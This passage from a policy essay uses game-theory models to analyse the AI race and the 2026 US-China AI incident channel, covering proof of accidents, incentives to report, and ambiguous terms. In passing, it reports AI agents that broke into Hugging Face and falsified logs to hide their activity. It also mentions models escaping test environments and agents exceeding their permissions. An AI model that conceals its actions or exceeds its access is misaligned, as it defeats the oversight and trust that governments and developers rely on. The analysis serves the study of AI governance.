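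When other people retell a model, they soon drop its conditions. Pascal's Chatbot Q&As' *RAND*, a newsletter item written by ChatGPT-5.1, calls the race "structurally biased toward dangerous acceleration" in its headline and leaves out that RAND's game becomes a stag hunt if the danger is large enough.

A headline that wrongly calls the AI race a prisoner's dilemma could help cause the race it predicts. RAND notes that in all its games a country wants to accelerate if it believes that its rival will. In the stag hunt with c = 3, a government should hold back if it is at least 67% confident that the other will too. Suppose American officials are 75% confident that China will hold back. After reading the headline, they think there is a 12% chance that it is right and China will race whatever happens. Their confidence falls to 66%, so they race. If Chinese officials read the same headline and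 reason in the same way, both countries race.

If c = 1, the headline would make no difference, because both countries would race anyway. Calling the game a prisoner's dilemma can therefore cause a race only if the label is wrong. Calling it a stag hunt can also be self-fulfilling, by raising each country's trust in the other above 67%. But if that label is wrong, a country that believes the label may hold back while the other races.

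Experiments show that a game's name can change how people play it. Varda Liberman, Steven Samuels and Lee Ross (2004) had students play a repeated prisoner's dilemma under one of two names. About two thirds cooperated in the first round of the "Community Game", but only about one third in the "Wall Street Game", although the payoffs were the same. Dormitory advisers had picked out students they thought likely to cooperate or defect, but their predictions were much less informative than the name of the game.

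Tore Ellingsen and colleagues (2012) found a similar difference, which vanished when the players moved one after the other. They concluded that the game's name changed what players expected of each other, not how much they wanted to cooperate. The same kind of change in expectations would turn RAND's stag hunt into a race.

Learning the theory may also change how people play. Robert Frank, Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan (1993) found that economics students defected in a prisoner's dilemma 60% of the time, compared with 39% for other students. But people more inclined to defect may choose to study economics, and researchers have since disagreed about how much of the gap the teaching causes.

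All of this evidence comes from people playing for small sums. The evidence about governments is limited to suggestive cases such as the missile gap, a false estimate that didn't come from a game matrix. In 2018 Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned that talk of an AI race could itself encourage one, and Arbel and Tokson now make a similar argument. Neither pair measured the effect, and no published study appears to have shown that a matrix changed a government's AI policy. Officials may use a matrix only to justify what they had already decided.

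An experiment could help to settle this question. The organisers of a crisis exercise could give every group the same facts about the AI race, but describe it to some groups as a prisoner's dilemma, to others as a stag hunt and to the rest without a label. They could ask players before the exercise how likely China is to hold back, then see whether the label changes their answers. RAND has run enough exercises to make this practical.

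## Which parts of AI diplomacy can models inform, and which need other kinds of analysis?

A payoff matrix can show two people that their disagreement is really about how much second place is worth. A negotiator also has to know what the other government fears, which official can make a company comply, and whether a word means the same thing in both languages. The AI dialogue that the United States and China announced in September 2026 is a good case for separating the questions models can inform from those that need other analysis, because its aims are modest and most of its details are undecided.

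### What the two governments announced

On 20 September Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed that the US and China alert each other to AI incidents. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the proposal left out chip export controls. Days later Trump and Xi agreed on a dialogue about AI's risks and benefits, and on a separate channel for incidents.

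Their governments described the agreement differently. The White House calls it the Super Intelligence Dialogue, and CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports its claim that both leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". China's foreign ministry calls it the "China-US AI Dialogue", according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. The next week, its spokesman still said "artificial intelligence" and wanted the United Nations to have a central role in governing it (Yeni Şafak, *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance*). CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* says the Chinese readouts stressed "respect, fairness and reciprocity".

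The Chinese and American accounts also differ on when the dialogue began. According to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), China's commerce ministry counts the September talks in the United States as the first AI dialogue and as part of the regular trade consultations. The American account, as reported by Yeni Şafak, puts the first talks in November. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) note in *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* that officials from both countries had already discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024.

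Neither the US nor China has published much detail about the communication channel they agreed to set up for AI incidents. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) reports that the White House didn't say when the channel would open, which incidents would justify using it, or what information the two countries would share.

The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent announced a further agreement that humans would always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In the Chinese account, Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi said more generally that AI should always remain under human control. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in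 charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how the military pledge would work or who would monitor it.

It isn't publicly clear whether the exchange due by November took place. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that the two sides had settled on 27 November as the date. If the leaders' conversation in Shenzhen counts as an exchange, they met the deadline anyway.

### Sorting the questions

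| Question for the negotiator | Method | Why |
|---|---|---|
| How good must the proof of an accident be? | model | the answer depends on the costs of two opposite errors |
| Will each side keep its promise to report? | model | a promise holds only if keeping it pays |
| What does a nearer deadline do? | model | intuition is poor at weighing future losses |
| What does each government fear? | area studies, interviews | payoffs have to come from somewhere |
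| Who can make companies comply? | institutional analysis | a signature doesn't create an inspector |
| What counts as an incident? | language and law | the two texts use different words |
| Which options exist at all? | history, interviews, exercises | a model contains only the options somebody put in |

### How good must the proof of an accident be?

Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted by The Straits Times, asks how one government could show that it hadn't ordered an attack if AI agents from its country got into the other country's sensitive infrastructure.

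Suppose American AI agents break into a Chinese power company. If the attack was deliberate, waiting leaves Beijing 6 points worse off than retaliating. If it was an accident, retaliating leaves Beijing 4 points worse off than waiting. Beijing should wait only if it thinks the chance of a deliberate attack is 40% or less.

Suppose Beijing thinks there is a 50% chance that Washington ordered an attack, and Washington calls to say it was an accident. A government that had ordered the attack would say the same thing, so the call on its own shouldn't change Beijing's estimate.

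Washington could also hand over records of what the agents did. Let v be the probability that Chinese experts would spot forged records, and assume that genuine records always pass. If the records pass, the chance that the attack was deliberate falls from 50% to (1 − v)/(2 − v), which is 40% or less if v is at least one third.

| Beijing's initial estimate that the attack was deliberate | Share of forgeries its experts must be able to spot |
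|---|---|
| 40% | 0% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 60% | 56% |
| 80% | 83% |

So the channel needs technical evidence as well as a phone line, and how much evidence depends on how suspicious the other side is initially. The model can't supply the values in the table's first column. Someone who has interviewed Chinese security officials might be able to, and the table shows that they should ask what the officials would assume if an American AI agent were found in a power company's network.

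The assumption that records are genuine is also doubtful. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* repeats a Reuters report that the agents that broke into Hugging Face tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. An honest government could therefore pass on false records without knowing it.

### Will the promise to report hold?

Suppose that each country's companies cause one serious incident a year that harms the other country. A prompt warning saves the victim 5, while the reporting government loses 2 through embarrassment and exposed secrets. Each government gets 3 if both report and 0 if neither does. If only one reports, it loses 2 and the other gets 5, so in any single year the game is a prisoner's dilemma.

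Now suppose that the other side discovers a concealed incident with probability q and then abandons the channel for good. The channel may also end for some unrelated reason, with probability h each year. Concealing an incident saves 2 now and risks losing 3 a year for the (1 − h)/h years that remain on average, so reporting pays if

q ≥ (2/3) × h/(1 − h).

| Chance per year that the channel ends anyway | Chance of discovery needed |
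|---|---|
| 10% | 7% |
| 25% | 22% |
| 40% | 44% |
| 60% | 100% |

This is the same effect that a near deadline had in RAND's work, where AGI ended the game. But a diplomatic channel can end in more ordinary ways, and only someone who knows the institutions would think to include them. The AI dialogue runs through the trade talks, and CNA notes that the tariff truce expires on 10 January 2027. If there is a 15% chance each year that an AI breakthrough makes the channel pointless, the chance of discovery required for compliance is 12%. If there is also a 30% chance that a trade dispute closes the channel, the required chance of discovery rises to about 45%. Moving the incident channel out of the trade talks could therefore do as much for compliance as better monitoring.

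The chance of discovery also varies with the incident. A hospital whose computers have failed knows that something happened, but nobody abroad would notice a model that escaped its test environment and never left the company's servers. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that a likely trigger for a warning would be an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites in either country, which the victim has some chance of spotting. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution also listed accidents during AI research, many of which would stay hidden. On these numbers, incidents that victims can spot are the better place to start.

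A commentator linked to China's state broadcaster goes further in Wallstreetcn's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, proposing that China and the United States agree on which incidents to report, how quickly, and what happens to a side that fails to report them. Penalties would do little to deter a government from hiding incidents that are unlikely to be discovered. If the chance of discovery is 5% and the government gains 2 payoff units by keeping quiet, the penalty must be at least 40 units to offset that gain, unless the government also values the future of the channel.

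### Who answers the phone, and what is an incident?

A government can't report incidents it doesn't know about. Triolo thinks that both countries would first need domestic rules requiring their main AI companies to report serious incidents, and then an agreed threshold for telling the other country. If each government heard about only half of its companies' incidents, the channel would be worth half as much to the other side. With a 25% chance of the channel ending each year, the required chance of discovery would then double from 22% to 44%. An analyst has to read the reporting laws and talk to the people who enforce them to find out whether the true share is a half or a tenth.

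Because each government is divided internally, the choice of office to run the AI channel could also determine whether anyone answers when the other side calls. Bessent and He lead the talks, but neither is responsible for tracing an intrusion into a power company. The navies that had to obey the 1972 US-Soviet agreement on incidents at sea met every year to review it. Triolo suggests dedicated technical staff for the channel, perhaps in the existing safety institutes.

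The wording of commitments also needs close reading. Bessent told CNBC that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes and, in the same sentence, that AI shouldn't be autonomous in "major military actions". A drone that picks its own target in a small skirmish breaks the first promise but may not break the second.

It is unclear which incidents the channel would cover. UDN, a Taiwanese newspaper, describes it as a channel for major *tufa shijian*, or "sudden incidents". China's Emergency Response Law uses that term for natural disasters, accidents, public health emergencies and "social safety" incidents, which can include unrest. Beijing's negotiators may not mean it in the legal sense, but if they do, a deepfake that brought crowds onto the streets could qualify. That would fit what researchers have found about the Communist Party's fears, but American officials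 could hardly promise to report political videos made by their own citizens. The term "SI incident" is also ambiguous. If "super intelligence" has its usual meaning of AI far beyond human ability, the term might include nothing that has happened so far. The administration uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, but a lawyer trying to avoid a commitment to report could read it literally.

No model would have turned up these problems, because a matrix with a row called "report" assumes that both players know what it means.

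### Options that nobody put in the matrix

Most of the games in the AI literature offer a choice between racing and holding back. An incident channel is neither of these. It came from diplomatic history, and other people with a stake in the talks have suggested further options:

- A scholar at Fudan University, writing in Global Times, proposes shared tests for agents that exceed their permissions, and human control over critical systems.
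- Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, told the Wallstreetcn commentator that his state could build trust with China first if Washington is slow.
- Gilad Abiri, in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), thinks that the next topic should be what developers must do before they release a system.
- MacCarthy and Schonander want technical experts to exchange methods for testing whether a model helps people to make biological weapons. They compare this to American and Soviet cooperation on techniques for verifying arms control.

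MacCarthy and Schonander also explain that such ideas develop in unofficial dialogue between experts. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have run one such dialogue on AI and national security since 2019, and it helped to prepare the Geneva meeting.

Analysts can use a model to test an option once someone has proposed it. Pre-release duties, for example, restrict companies directly and would slow each country down, so analysts need to check whether a country does better by skipping them when its rival doesn't. That question mostly doesn't arise for an incident channel, which is probably why the two governments started with one.

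### Checking whether a story is consistent

A model can also expose an assumption in a negotiator's account. For example, it could help test whether Bessent's claim that the military pledge had "nothing to do with competition" is plausible.

Suppose that winning a military clash is worth 10 more than losing it, and that an unintended war would leave each side worse off by 50. Removing human approval makes a force faster, which raises its chance of winning by 10 percentage points whatever the other side does, a gain of 1. It also raises the chance of an unintended war. If that increase is below 2 percentage points, each side gains by removing human approval, but if both do so, their gains in speed cancel out and the added danger makes both worse off. A pledge to keep human approval then faces a prisoner's dilemma, because competition gives each side a reason to break it. If the increase is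 above 2 points, each side would keep human approval even without a pledge.

Bessent's claim is therefore true only if autonomy brings little advantage or a lot of danger. That may well be the case for nuclear weapons, but it looks less likely for air defence, where seconds matter. Negotiators can't settle the question with arithmetic alone, but doing the arithmetic shows them why they should ask officers about each kind of weapon separately.

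### Two readings of the same channel

War on the Rocks (2026) analyses the September agreement as a confidence-building measure, meaning a voluntary, non-binding step that makes rivals more transparent to each other and reduces the risk of accidental escalation. On this reading, the channel doesn't restrain AI development, shift the balance of power or provide for verification, and it should not be judged as arms control. The channel is possible because neither country wants to stumble into a war triggered by an AI system. According to the article, a false intelligence report written by AI nearly caused such a war in the spring of 2026, during American operations against Iran.

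Its evidence comes mostly from the Cold War. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and used it during the Middle East wars of 1967 and 1973. In 1987 they added centres for reducing nuclear risk, and in 2013 they extended the centres' role to cyber crises. In October 2016 President Obama used the hotline to warn Vladimir Putin about interference in the American election. Such measures are also easy to drop. In 2023 Russia stopped sharing the military information that a European agreement called for.

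The reporting game above gives a less hopeful reading, but it leaves out the fear of war. Suppose that a victim who discovers a concealed incident retaliates, which lowers the culprit's payoff by 10. Reporting is then immediately worthwhile if the chance of discovery is at least 20%, however soon the channel might end. For an intrusion that could look like an attack, the two readings agree that a voluntary channel can work, even close to a deadline. They disagree about hidden accidents inside laboratories, where a government has little to fear from silence and the game predicts that governments will stop reporting as the stakes rise. From a confidence-building standpoint, a few voluntary reports are still better than none.

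Historical analysis is better at showing how the use of a channel can change. The nuclear hotline came to be used for election interference by computer, which nobody was planning for in 1963, and a game with two fixed choices cannot represent that change. However, the game shows more precisely than a list of precedents when a channel will fail.

Cold War precedents can also mislead when applied to the United States and China. After a Chinese fighter and an American surveillance plane collided in 2001, American diplomats struggled for hours to reach anyone in authority in Beijing. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. American officials have long reported a Chinese argument that crisis hotlines are like seat belts for a speeding driver, because they let the US military operate near China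 with less fear of the consequences. If Chinese officials believe this, a reliable channel has a drawback for them that it didn't have for Moscow, and a game with payoffs taken from the Cold War would overestimate how often they answer. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects no grand bargain on AI for the foreseeable future, and Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations told a panel that September's results may be close to the most the relationship allows.

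### Expert judgment has a poor record too

One objection to this division of labour is that historians and area specialists are also biased, and there is little sign that they predict any better.

Knowledge of a rival's past behaviour can mislead analysts, as it did before the Cuban missile crisis. On 19 September 1962, American intelligence agencies, which employed some of the country's best experts on the Soviet Union, concluded that putting nuclear missiles in Cuba would be incompatible with Soviet practice, although the missiles were already arriving.

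Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) tested 284 experts on more than 80,000 forecasts, typically about whether something would rise, fall or stay the same. The experts' forecasts were less accurate than giving the three outcomes equal probabilities, and less accurate than simple extrapolation. William Grove and colleagues (2000) pooled 136 studies, mostly in medicine and psychology, that compared experts' judgment with a mechanical rule. The rule was substantially more accurate in between a third and a half of the studies, and the experts were substantially more accurate in 6% to 16%.

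Sources also have interests. The Chinese commentator who wants binding rules on reporting is tied to the state, and the main source for the military pledge is the American official who counts it among the trip's achievements. Experts are sometimes right. Before Shenzhen, Dylan Loh of Nanyang Technological University told AFP that the spying scandal around Nvidia's former chief executive wouldn't dominate the agenda, and Bessent says the two leaders didn't discuss the allegations. But this was easy to predict, and we again have only Bessent's account.

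The objection is strongest against using area knowledge to predict whether Beijing will report an incident in 2028. It is much weaker against area specialists' work on present questions, such as whether a Chinese law defines a term broadly or which American agency can order a company to hand over its logs. Other specialists can check those answers, so a biased reading of a statute is easier to catch than a biased forecast.

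Tetlock's results give some guidance on the numbers that require a forecast, such as the 50% suspicion or the 30% chance that a trade dispute closes the channel. Experts who drew on many ideas did better than those who applied one big idea to everything, whether that idea was a game or a theory of Chinese strategic culture. A negotiating team could ask several specialists for each number before they hear one another's views, and run the model on the whole range. If their estimates of the suspicion run from 40% to 80%, the share of forgeries that Chinese experts must be able to spot runs from none to 83%, and the team should ask for stronger evidence than its favourite specialist recommends. The team could also write down forecasts, such as whether either government will send a real alert through the channel by the end of 2027, and score them later.
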